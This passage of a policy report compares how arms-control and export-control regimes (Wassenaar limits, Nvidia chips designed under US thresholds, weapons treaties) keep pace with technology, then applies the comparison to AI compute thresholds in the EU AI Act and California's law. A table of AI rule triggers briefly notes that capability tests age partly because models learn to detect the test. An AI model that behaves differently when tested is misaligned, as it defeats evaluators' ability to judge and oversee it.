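A numerical limit is much easier to apply than the definition of intrusion software, but in computing it goes out of date quickly. During the 1990s governments measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1996 the United States required a licence to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a military user in a country such as China or Russia. In 1999 Apple launched a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, which it advertised as a machine that the US government classed as a weapon. By 2002 the United States had raised the 2,000 MTOPS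 limit to 190,000.

Raising the number was not enough, because the formula no longer clearly separated supercomputers from clusters of ordinary processors. In December 2005 the Wassenaar members adopted a new measure called adjusted peak performance, or APP:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is the peak speed of each processor, in trillions of 64-bit calculations per second. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for other processors. Vector processors apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were typical of specialised supercomputers. The result is in weighted teraflops.

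For example, a machine with 100 ordinary processors, each with a speed of 0.5, has an APP of 100 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 15. It would have been over the limit agreed in 2014 and under the one agreed a year later.

| Wassenaar decision | Limit in weighted teraflops |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.75 |
| 2011 | 3 |
| 2013 | 8 |
| 2014 | 12.5 |
| 2015 | 16 |
| 2017 | 29 |

The limit rose almost 39-fold in twelve years, doubling about every 2.3 years. Members have since raised it to 70. Each increase released machines that had become too common to control, but only after national governments had enacted it. The Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) about five months after the 2014 plenary, and its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) about nine months after the 2015 plenary.

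Yearly updates kept the limit roughly in line with the market, but the members changed the APP formula much less often. APP counts only 64-bit calculations, which matter for simulating weather or nuclear explosions. AI models mostly use 16-bit or shorter numbers, so a chip can be extremely good at AI and still have a modest APP. Raising the limit could not correct that, and the United States eventually wrote separate limits for AI chips.

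### What Russia blocked and what still passed

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 divided the Wassenaar Arrangement, to which both countries belong. Russia has since vetoed several proposed additions to the list. It reportedly blocked American proposals on quantum technologies in 2023. That year the Dutch trade minister thought Russia might block a proposal to control equipment for making advanced chips.

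The veto also applies to membership. According to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), Montenegro's government said Russia was blocking the country's application even though Montenegro had met every condition. The other members cannot expel Russia because the arrangement has no expulsion procedure (WorldECR, 2024). WorldECR cites an analysis which concludes that Russia values membership partly for its international status and partly because it can veto proposals that might harm its interests.

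Less sensitive changes have continued:

- In 2023 the members added controls on equipment for making certain electronic components and clarified entries on sonar, encryption and other subjects.
- In 2024 the export control regimes made only a limited number of changes. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) attributes this to Russia's behaviour.
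- In December 2025 the Wassenaar plenary updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), it also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance.

The members therefore still maintain the old list reasonably well but cannot agree on some of the technologies that have become most important since they wrote it. Their next plenary, marking the arrangement's thirtieth anniversary, was scheduled for December 2026 in Vienna, and they had announced no result by early December.

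Russia is one of several causes of delay. Brockmann and Héau point out that technology can change so quickly that a proposed control is partly outdated before members agree on it. The United States has also become less involved. SIPRI cites reports that the Commerce Department restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025.

The Australia Group is a useful comparison because it also requires consensus but does not include Russia. It added a chemical used to make weapons to its list in 2023 and updated its lists again in June 2026. Montenegro declared in 2025 that it would follow the group's rules, which it could do without any member's permission. The group's updates suggest that consensus can work for technical lists when members broadly agree on whom to keep the goods from. However, the group has not had to decide on advanced chips or quantum computers, where members' commercial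 interests differ more.

### Matching controls outside the regime

The United States and its allies responded by adopting similar controls separately. On 6 September 2024 the US government began requiring licences for quantum computers and related parts, chip-making equipment, technology for gate-all-around transistors and some 3D-printing equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) acknowledged that the relevant regime had not yet adopted these controls. American law still requires the government to try to get them added to the regime's list.

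The requirement covers exports to every country, but under License Exception IEC ("Implemented Export Controls"), American companies can generally export an item without applying for a licence if the destination country has enacted equivalent controls on it. The first eligible countries were close allies in Western Europe, plus Australia and Japan, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Qualms About Quantum*. The bureau adds countries to an online table as they pass matching rules, so the group can grow without a meeting or a vote. Governments outside the group have a commercial reason to join, because their companies could then get American equipment more easily.

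For countries without the exemption, the bureau normally approves sales to close partners and refuses sales to China, Russia and other countries of concern. It examines the rest case by case.

The EU had a legal difficulty because the Commission may update the common list only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted in the regimes or by treaty. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted additional commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", although the arrangement had not adopted them. The Commission treated these commitments as sufficient grounds for an update, which is a generous reading of its powers, but the governments whose authority it might have infringed had all agreed.

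The Commission adopted the new list on 8 September 2025. The European Parliament and the Council of member states then had two months to object, and neither did. The list took effect on 15 November, less than six months after the governments' notice. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* calls it the first update to go beyond what the regimes had agreed. Britain introduced similar entries on 16 December.

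The EU did the same in 2026, when it added more chip-making equipment and some advanced computing chips. The changes took effect on 20 November, according to AEB's *Check your material master*.

| Controlled technology | Wassenaar decision | US control in force | EU control in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion software | December 2013 | March 2022 | December 2014 |
| Software for designing gate-all-around transistors | December 2021 | October 2022 | January 2023 |
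| Quantum computers | None | September 2024 | November 2025 |

### Speed against a common list

Matching controls are faster than waiting for Russia to drop its veto. Wassenaar members had discussed key emerging technologies for several years without reaching agreement, while the United States could put its rule into effect the day it was published. SIPRI argues that the arrangement still contributed, because governments discussed quantum computers, chips and 3D printing there before adopting their own controls. The allies therefore did not have to repeat the technical work.

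Part of that speed came from asking for public comments only after the 2024 rule had taken effect, with a deadline of 5 November. In 2015, the bureau had asked for comments on intrusion software before imposing any controls. An error in the 2024 rule would have affected companies while officials were still reviewing comments.

The other objection is that separate laws can diverge. The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026), reporting on an analysis by the London research institute IISS, describes the allies' quantum controls as largely harmonised but legally separate. Even in the EU, some governments keep national lists alongside the common one. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that other member states may use these lists to impose their own licence requirements. A company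 selling the same instrument from two countries may have to check two definitions. A non-member that used to copy the Wassenaar list no longer has a single complete list to copy.

Fragmentation is a problem, but governments can reduce it by copying one another's wording. China's absence is harder to remedy. China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and applied to the other regimes in the 2000s, but members had doubts about its export record and the applications stalled. It later built its own controls, and since 2023 it has extended them to more critical minerals and the technology for processing them. It has used them to retaliate against American restrictions and to pressure Japan. SIPRI warns that this cycle of restrictions and retaliation damages the trust that common controls depend on, and suggests reviewing China's applications.

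China had never been a member of Wassenaar, so the workaround did not exclude it. Admitting China now could give non-members more reason to see the lists as fair, and might encourage Beijing to align its own controls with them. But under the consensus rule, China could then veto controls on advanced chips, and the United States designed many of those controls specifically to restrict sales to China. The allies cannot expect China to help run a system that they use against it. China would be more likely to cooperate on a list limited to goods that it also wants to keep from spreading.

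### Chips designed to fit under the limit

The American limits on AI chips show what can happen when a government sets its own thresholds and companies design products around them. On 7 October 2022 the United States required licences for selling certain chips to China. A chip came under the main rule if it met two conditions:

- Its processing score was at least 4,800. The score is the number of calculations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it uses.
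- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

The A100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, performs 312 trillion 16-bit calculations per second, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links run at 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a licence. In November 2022, about a month after the rule, Nvidia introduced the A800 for the Chinese market, with the same processing score but links that ran at 400 gigabytes per second.

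The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap about a year later. It dropped the condition on link speed, so a score of 4,800 was enough on its own to bring a chip under the controls. It also introduced performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop companies from avoiding the limit by combining many small chips. A lower tier of controls covered chips with either a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

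Nvidia then designed the H20. Its score of 2,368 was just below the threshold in one test, and its density of about 2.9 was just below the threshold in the other.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | 2022 limits | 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not covered | Not covered |

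Nvidia obeyed the law, and the limits had an effect, since the H20 has less than half the A100's processing score. But the 2023 rule did not limit memory speed, which strongly affects how fast a chip can run a trained AI model. The H20 has faster memory than the H100, a much more powerful Nvidia chip that needed a licence.

A government acting alone can loosen its export limits as quickly as it tightened them. The US government required a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and agreed within months to let sales resume. In December 2025 President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, whose processing score is more than six times as high.

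Chinese companies also found that they could use controlled chips without importing them, by renting time over the internet on Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Officials can measure a chip's score before it is shipped, but to apply the new rule they must know who uses it afterwards. A cloud customer can hide behind an intermediary or divide its work among several providers, so enforcement will depend heavily on what data centre operators know about their customers and are willing to report.

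## Which mechanisms worked, how fast and why

Governments took less than two weeks to agree that using germ weapons violates the BWC, and almost twelve years to bring the blinding laser ban into force. The table lists these and thirteen other attempts to update weapons rules. The times in brackets count from the date in the previous column.

| Measure | First formal proposal | Adoption | Entry into force | United States, Russia and China | Change in behaviour |
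|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding laser protocol (CCW) | November 1986 | October 1995 (8 years 11 months) | July 1998 (2 years 9 months) | All joined | US cancelled a weapon; no confirmed use |
| Amended mine protocol (CCW) | February 1993 | May 1996 (3 years 3 months) | December 1998 (2 years 7 months) | All joined | Little clear evidence |
| Explosive remnants protocol (CCW) | December 2000 | November 2003 (2 years 11 months) | November 2006 (2 years 11 months) | All joined | Unproven |
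| Mine Ban Treaty | October 1996 | September 1997 (11 months) | March 1999 (1 year 5 months) | None joined | Large among parties, but five left |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Autumn 2006 | May 2008 (about 1 year 7 months) | August 2010 (2 years 2 months) | None joined | Large among parties, but one left |
| Understanding on use (BWC) | November 1996 | December 1996 (under two weeks) | At once | All are parties | None visible |
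| Novichok listing (CWC) | October 2018 | November 2019 (13 months) | June 2020 (6 months) | All are parties | None visible |
| Understanding on sprayed anaesthetics (CWC) | 2014 at the earliest | December 2021 (up to 7 years) | At once | Russia and China voted against | Unknown |
| Intrusion software (Wassenaar) | Confidential | December 2013 | EU 2014 (1 year), US 2022 (over 8 years) | China is not a member | Exporters need licences |
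| Transistor design software (Wassenaar) | Confidential | December 2021 | US 2022 (10 months), EU 2023 (13 months) | China is not a member | Exporters need licences |
| Quantum computers (matching national controls) | Confidential | September 2024 (US) | US at once, EU November 2025 | United States only | Exporters need licences |
| Anti-vehicle mine protocol (CCW) | 2001 | Abandoned in November 2006 | None | None | 25 states made voluntary pledges |
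| Cluster munitions protocol (CCW) | Autumn 2006 | Rejected in November 2011 | None | None | None |
| Verification protocol (BWC) | By September 1994 | Rejected in July 2001 | None | None | None |
| Autonomous weapons protocol (CCW) | August 2018 | None after 8 years 4 months | None | None | None |

Governments moved fastest when they had little to give up. The BWC understanding confirmed what nearly every party already believed, and when states agreed to list the Novichok agents, none admitted to owning them. The Mine Ban Treaty is an exception. Its parties finished it in eleven months even though many of them had to give up mines they owned, but governments that wanted to keep their mines had no say in the text.

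The CCW has the most uneven record. Its parties have adopted three of the six protocols in the table, failed to adopt two, and still have no mandate for a binding text on the sixth, which covers autonomous weapons. The three adopted protocols took about the same time to become binding after adoption, so nearly all the difference in their speed comes from the time before it.

### Starting the clock at the weapon

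In *Can We Still Regulate Emerging Technologies?*, Kühn (2019) doubts that diplomats, who often worry that technology now moves too fast for them, ever kept up with it. By his count, states took almost 25 years to agree on global rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. Almost 50 years passed between the first long-range rockets and the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export control group founded in 1987. Kühn counts from the appearance of the weapon rather than from the proposal to regulate it, which considerably changes how the mechanisms rank by speed.

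| Rule | From formal proposal to adoption | From first known or wide use | From the first such weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | 11 months | More than 50 years (Second World War) | More than a century |
| Novichok listing | 13 months | Almost 21 months (Salisbury) | More than 40 years |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | About 1 year 7 months | 44 years (American bombing of Laos from 1964) | More than 60 years |
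| Blinding laser protocol | 8 years 11 months | Adopted before any confirmed use | About 13 years (British naval laser) |

Time from the proposal to the ban measures how long the diplomacy took, and time from the weapon's appearance measures how long people lived with it before a ban. The laser ban was the slowest of the four by the first measure and the quickest by the second, while the mine ban was the quickest by the first and the slowest by the second.

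The BWC can even cover a technology before anyone has demonstrated it. The parties confirmed in 1986 that the ban covered artificially created germs, sixteen years before researchers announced they had built poliovirus. A list of banned agents could not have done this, because nobody yet knew what to put on it.

### What counts as success

A measure can be said to have worked if states agreed on a text, if the text covers the technology, or if states acted differently because of it. The blinding laser protocol comes closest to meeting all three tests. Protocol V applies to almost any explosive munition, but nobody has shown that it led to more clearance of unexploded munitions. The BWC covered everything the Soviet biological weapons program was making but did not stop the program. The Wassenaar computer limit restricted what companies could sell, but it measured the wrong kind of calculation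 for AI chips.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) judge arms control solely by whether states hold back in developing, building, deploying or using a weapon. By this standard they rate the laser ban a success, the original 1980 mine protocol a failure, and the mine and cluster munitions bans "generally successful, with some exceptions". They wrote before six withdrawals from those two treaties. Their verdict is also hard to reconcile with Crootof's point, which they quote, that a ban can hardly be called successful if the states that make or use the weapon do not join.

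Scharre and Lamberth also conclude that an agreement's legal status has little or no effect on its success. States broke binding rules against gas in the First World War and against bombing undefended cities in the Second, yet they have followed the informal rules of the Australia Group. The table seems to support this conclusion, since informal export lists changed what companies had to do, while the effect of Protocol V remains unproven. But governments write those lists into national law and can punish violators, so the lists are better evidence about the value of domestic enforcement than about whether law matters.

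Scharre and Lamberth argue that states keep to a rule in wartime mainly because they fear the enemy will respond in kind. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate with it. The same reasoning helps explain why Russia's neighbours left the mine ban, which Russia had never accepted.

### Military usefulness

Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, looked for traits that make states more or less willing to regulate a weapon. He found six:

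- how effective it is
- how new it is
- how widely armies have deployed it
- whether military hospitals can treat the wounds
- whether it threatens the existing balance of power
- how bad its public reputation is.

Watts thinks a weapon's effectiveness may matter most, especially when it can reach enemies that other weapons cannot or win a war by itself. Effectiveness explains who joined the agreements in the table better than any other single factor. The United States, Russia and China all accepted the three CCW protocols, which let them keep nearly every weapon they valued, but none of them joined the two treaties that banned weapons they wanted. The failed protocol on anti-vehicle mines and the deadlock over autonomous weapons fit the same pattern.

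Laura Bruun of SIPRI goes further, writing that the CCW's outright bans mainly cover weapons in which states had shown no military interest, such as blinding lasers. That is too strong, because the US Army was about to buy a blinding laser. Chemical weapons are also a difficulty for the theory. Most states have given them up even though, as Scharre and Lamberth point out, the mere threat of gas forces enemy soldiers into masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot.

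A government may also support banning a useful weapon if it expects its rivals to benefit more from it. In 1907 Britain supported renewing a temporary ban on dropping explosives from balloons, partly because air power threatened its naval supremacy. France, Germany, Japan and Russia had accepted the original ban in 1899 but did not ratify the renewal.

Governments can also change their minds during negotiations about how useful a weapon is. Project Ploughshares notes that many governments once thought landmines and cluster bombs indispensable and now reject them. Analysts can therefore easily argue in a circle by calling a weapon useless because states agreed to give it up.

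Some banned weapons cause wounds that are unusually hard to treat, but others do not. States banned weapons designed to destroy the retina with a laser, which doctors cannot repair, and weapons designed to injure with fragments that ordinary X-rays cannot detect, such as glass. But they also banned mines and cluster munitions, which mostly cause wounds that field hospitals know how to treat. An autonomous drone would injure people with the same bullets and explosives as other weapons, so the kind of wounds it causes makes a ban less likely.

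In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied his own list and predicted that states were unlikely to accept a specific treaty soon, mainly because it was uncertain how effective the weapons would be. The prediction has held for ten years.

### How a rule describes the weapon

Supporters of a new rule also have to decide how to describe what it prohibits. Bruun finds four bases for prohibitions in existing treaties, each with a different weakness.

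| Basis | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical description | Munitions that release explosive submunitions | A manufacturer can change the design |
| Function | Mines set off by a person's presence | Harmless products may do the same thing |
| Effect | Lasers that cause permanent blindness | The effect may be clear only after use |
| Use | Dropping incendiary weapons on military targets among civilians | Armies keep the weapon and may misuse it in war |

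The biological and chemical weapons conventions define their bans by the owner's purpose. Bruun classes them under physical description, but purpose is better treated as a fifth basis. A purpose-based ban best covers new inventions but is the hardest for outsiders to check. The laser protocol combines purpose with effect, since it covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind.

Bruun recommends that rules on autonomous weapons focus on function. States could prohibit giving software so much of the targeting that the user no longer has the necessary control. Such a rule would regulate how people and machines make a decision, which may be a first for an arms control treaty. States would also not have to decide which objects count as autonomous weapons.

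Scharre and Lamberth find that simple, complete bans work better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Three entries in their historical list cover agreements that only regulated a weapon's use (for submarines, landmines and incendiary weapons), and none was a clear success. Once a war begins, soldiers who already have the weapon tend to extend its use to forbidden targets. But states usually choose rules on use for weapons they want to keep, so these agreements might have failed even with simpler wording.

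A narrow definition makes agreement easier, as with the laser protocol, which does not cover rangefinders or target markers. The cluster munitions treaty puts its exceptions in the definition, so the ban still sounds absolute. Australia, for example, made sure it could keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank submunitions.

Narrow wording also makes a rule easier to evade. In 1899 states banned projectiles that spread poison gas, and in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters instead. The CWC's schedules and the American chip limits had similar gaps. Scharre and Lamberth therefore advise that rules for weapons that do not exist yet describe the intended result and leave out technical details that may change.

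### Timing and shocking events

The laser protocol is the only measure in the table that banned a weapon before anyone was known to have used it in war. Project Ploughshares calls it a major exception, because most bans came only after a weapon had done obvious harm. An early ban spares armies from giving up weapons they already own, but governments may be unwilling to renounce a weapon before they know how useful it is.

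An article on the ICRC's blog suggests that the best moment to regulate a weapon is when it is about to become practical, as blinding lasers were in 1995. That moment is harder to recognise for autonomous weapons, because armies add autonomous functions to existing systems one at a time.

Early action can fail completely and still be useful later. All six treaties that Project Ploughshares studied followed weaker agreements on the same subject. The weak mine protocols of 1980 and 1996, for example, gave campaigners something specific to criticise.

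Shocking events help explain when states act, but they do not explain the result very well. The Salisbury poisoning led to a formal proposal within about seven months, and Norway began its cluster munitions talks soon after the 2006 war in Lebanon. But 19 years passed between the Moscow theatre siege and the CWC decision on sprayed anaesthetics, and the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk never led to inspections. The campaign against blinding lasers had no comparable event, so the ICRC reminded people of First World War gas attacks.

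### States that can block and groups that campaign

The consensus rule explains some of the failures in the table, but states also adopted the laser ban, Protocol V and the BWC understandings by consensus. The contrast between the Australia Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement suggests that disagreement among members matters more than the rule itself. States can adopt a measure over objections by voting, but the vote does not make the objectors comply.

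Agreement is also easier when fewer states have to take part. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on very complicated nuclear treaties because only two governments had to accept them. But treaties between two countries are vulnerable when other countries acquire similar weapons. In 2001 the United States announced that it was leaving a treaty limiting missile defences because it was concerned about missiles from North Korea and Iran. Russia and American strategists both complained that the treaty on intermediate-range missiles did not restrict China, though the United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of violations.

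Supporters of a ban can respond to a veto by leaving. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* notes that campaigners against mines and cluster munitions each left the CCW after one failed review conference. Those working on autonomous weapons stayed for two review cycles over ten years, partly because the pandemic disrupted the talks. A third cycle ended in November 2026 with the same result.

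Public campaigns were important for the bans on lasers, mines and cluster munitions. They played little part in the Novichok listing or the export lists, which governments and technical experts handled among themselves. The size of a campaign doesn't predict its success. More than a thousand organisations joined the mine campaign, but only the much smaller laser campaign produced a ban that the United States, Russia and China all accepted.

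The message may matter more. People can easily imagine being blind, and mine campaigners had hospital statistics and photographs of people who had lost limbs. Autonomous weapons cause no distinctive injury, and the phrase "killer robots" attracts attention but makes the problem sound like science fiction. Project Ploughshares suggests arguing from human dignity that people should not leave decisions over human life to machines. It also notes, citing Rosert and Sauer, that the laser ban was based on preventing unnecessary suffering among combatants. Every army therefore had its own soldiers to protect, which may have made the ban easier to accept than one mainly protecting foreign civilians.

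### When updating the text is not enough

Maas (2019), in *Innovation-Proof Governance for Military AI*, describes how new technology can disrupt existing rules. Direct disruption occurs when a new capability does not fit a treaty's categories. Indirect disruption occurs when the technology changes the risks, or what states want or value, even though the old wording still applies.

The omission of Novichok agents from the chemical weapons schedules and Nvidia's A800 chip, which escaped American limits because of its slower links, are examples of direct disruption. Governments fixed both by changing the text. The withdrawals from the mine ban are closer to indirect disruption. The treaty's definition still covered the mines that Finland and Poland wanted, but the war in Ukraine had made those mines seem more valuable. A faster amendment procedure would not have kept either country in the treaty.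 The cause was mostly political, though, so the withdrawals fit Maas's category only in part.

*International Law Does Not Compute*, also by Maas, considers three ways AI might affect international law as a whole: states might develop the law to deal with new situations, AI might displace some of it by automating legal work, or AI might help to destroy the legal order. Rayón-Viña's review of Maas's 2025 book on AI governance reports Maas's view that regulation fails when it focuses on the artefact. The weapons record only partly supports this. The mine ban focuses on a physical object and still led to the destruction of large stocks, probably because mines have changed so little.

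Kühn warns against blaming technology for changes in political interest. He argues that in the past, states that wanted to keep an arms control agreement used technical working groups to adapt it to new weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement still has technical experts, but they cannot overcome a Russian veto.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Fifteen attempts are too few for statistical analysis, and many are connected. Norway copied much of Canada's method, and both countries' treaties grew out of failed talks in the CCW. The causes also occurred together. Blinding lasers had limited military value, were narrowly defined, faced an active campaign and had no established place in armies, so nobody can say which of these was decisive. An early ban on a highly useful weapon would help separate the causes, but the table has no such case.

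The choice of cases also makes updating look more common than it is, because nobody keeps a list of weapons that governments never tried to regulate. Scharre and Lamberth stress that states usually compete in military technology without any arms control. A government that has hidden a weapon, as the Soviet Union did, may also look the same from outside as one that has given it up.

The judgements in the last column of the first table are therefore less certain than the dates. Watts admits that politics, timing and even personalities can outweigh the traits on his list, and that states may accept limits on a weapon's use even if they reject a ban. The link between a weapon's usefulness and the great powers' decisions to join is the most consistent pattern, but it depends heavily on five agreements about conventional weapons. If the United States and Russia accepted a binding protocol on autonomous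 weapons, that pattern would look much weaker.

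## How AI rules go out of date

Anti-personnel mines have changed so little that a 1997 definition still covers new ones. AI models change within months, so how long a rule stays useful depends heavily on what lawmakers base it on. They have five main choices.

| Trigger | Example | How it ages |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations used to train a model | Better methods produce the same capability with less computation |
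| Tested capabilities | A score on a standard test | Scores reach the ceiling, or models learn to detect the test |
| Uses | Sorting job applications | Slowly, but one model can serve thousands of uses |
| Chips | A processing score that requires an export licence | Companies design chips that fall just under the limit |
| Developers | Annual revenue above $500 million | Smaller companies catch up with the leaders |

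Rules on how AI is used last longest because people want much the same things from new systems as from old ones, but even these rules can go out of date. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act classified AI almost entirely by use. ChatGPT, which has no single use, appeared in November 2022, and legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models before adopting the act in 2024.

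Tests of capability go out of date much faster. Researchers published MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in 2020, when the best language model scored 43.9 per cent. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 per cent by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. Scores can't legitimately go much above 93 per cent, because about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU results. A law that applied to models scoring at least 90 per cent would not have covered GPT-4. It would now cover almost any leading model, and a regulator couldn't use the scores to determine which models were more dangerous.

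### Counting computation

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A compute threshold is a legal trigger set at the total number of these operations used to train a model. Engineers often estimate the total with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training text. A model that uses one trillion parameters for each token and trains on 17 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^26 FLOP. The main advantage of compute thresholds is that a developer can do this calculation before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists.

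California's law on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models, applies to those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, explains that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and software rewards good results. A company therefore cannot stay under the limit by moving computation from the first stage of training to a later one.

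### What a delay costs

Suppose a government forbids training above 10^26 FLOP because it considers the resulting models too dangerous. Suppose also that better methods cut the compute needed for any given capability to a third each year. After *t* years, a developer who trains exactly at the limit can build a model that would originally have needed 3^*t* × 10^26 FLOP. This adjusted figure is called effective compute. The same limit therefore allows 3 times as much effective compute after one year and 27 times as much after three.

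The rate of three is an assumption, though a reasonable one. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, or fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their range ran from 14 months (a factor of 1.8 a year) to 5 months (a factor of 5.3).

| Delay | Weapons measure that took about as long | Assumed rate (3 a year) | Central estimate (2.8) | Range |
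|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Wassenaar control, from joint decision to national law | 3 | 2.8 | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| 20 months | Novichok listing, from proposal to entry into force | 6 | 5.7 | 2.7 to 16 |
| 3 years | Explosive remnants protocol, from proposal to adoption | 27 | 23 | 6 to 150 |
| 9 years | Blinding laser protocol, from proposal to adoption | 20,000 | 12,000 | 210 to 3.2 million |

To keep restricting the same capability, the government would have to lower its limit to about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP after 20 months and 3.7 × 10^24 after three years. After nine years the limit would be about 5 × 10^21, a sixtieth of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Nobody knows whether such a small training run could ever produce a dangerous model, so the last row is only an illustration. The first three rows are more useful because they show that even a procedure as quick as the one for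 the chemical weapons schedules would leave an AI limit several times too loose.

The estimate also relies on data that predate the latest models. In a forum comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guessed that the methods that became available in 2026 had roughly tripled effective compute. That fits the assumed rate, but it is one person's inference from published charts.

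The same discussion quotes a statement from Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and "in many cases" considerably less. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that the figure included reinforcement learning. Some of those models were among the most capable in the world when they were released, yet they fall below California's threshold. Anthropic still counts as a frontier developer if it has trained even one larger model, and Nesov thinks it likely has.

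backslashN called this bad news for any international agreement that relies on monitoring large computing clusters, because an unmonitored cluster could become dangerous sooner than planners expected. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If a leading model needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP with older methods, a threefold improvement would still leave it at 10^26, which few organisations can afford. His point buys time, but only about a year of it for each further threefold improvement.

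### Raising the limit or lowering it

Chips also get cheaper, so each year more companies can reach a fixed threshold. Orrick calls this scope creep, because a law aimed at a few rich companies could end up covering many ordinary ones. The usual remedy is to raise the threshold, as the Wassenaar members repeatedly did with their limit on computer performance.

Raising a compute threshold makes sense if the law is meant to follow the leading developers. But if the law is meant to contain a particular danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall, because that capability needs less compute each year. A single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long. If an agreement doesn't state the purpose of its threshold, its parties will argue at every update about whether to raise or lower it.

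### What the arithmetic leaves out

Training compute doesn't include the computation a model uses to answer questions. Developers can let a model work through a problem at length, or have it produce many answers and select the best. On many reasoning tests, a hundredfold increase in this computation raises scores from about 20 to 80 per cent. Two users of the same model can therefore get very different capabilities from it, but a threshold based on training compute doesn't distinguish between them.

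AI chips can do more calculations per second with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, and Nesov puts the difference at 4.4 times for Nvidia's newest design. If a law counts a calculation in either format as one operation, a company that only switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers will appear to be using more compute. When a small model learns from a larger one's answers, its own training compute understates what went into it.

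Training compute is still useful as a regulatory trigger. It is one of the few things a regulator can estimate in advance, and a model trained with very little of it is unlikely to be at the frontier. But it works better as a reason to examine a model closely than as a measure of how dangerous the model is.

### Update clauses in existing rules

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". Its developer must assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft, but can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using other criteria such as test results and the number of business users, and a panel of independent experts can alert it to such models. The threshold therefore works somewhat like the schedules in the CWC, which guide inspectors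 but do not define what is illegal.

Article 51 of the act requires the Commission to change the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. The European Parliament and the Council of member states then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If effective compute tripled each year, it would grow by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 in that time. Deciding on a new number is likely to take longer than waiting for objections. The Commission did not change the 10^25 threshold when it issued guidelines in July 2025, just before the duties for these models began to apply. The act allowed the Commission to fine the models' developers from August 2026.

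California's technology department can only recommend changes to the definitions in the state's frontier AI law, and the legislature may ignore its recommendations. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the department to consider whether the definitions still fit the frontier, taking account of similar thresholds in federal law and international standards. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists the definitions under review, including the revenue test of $500 million for large developers. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027 and then every year, according to California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, so the review will have to deal almost at once with frontier models trained below the training threshold. In November 2026 the state also released plans for mandatory safety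 standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

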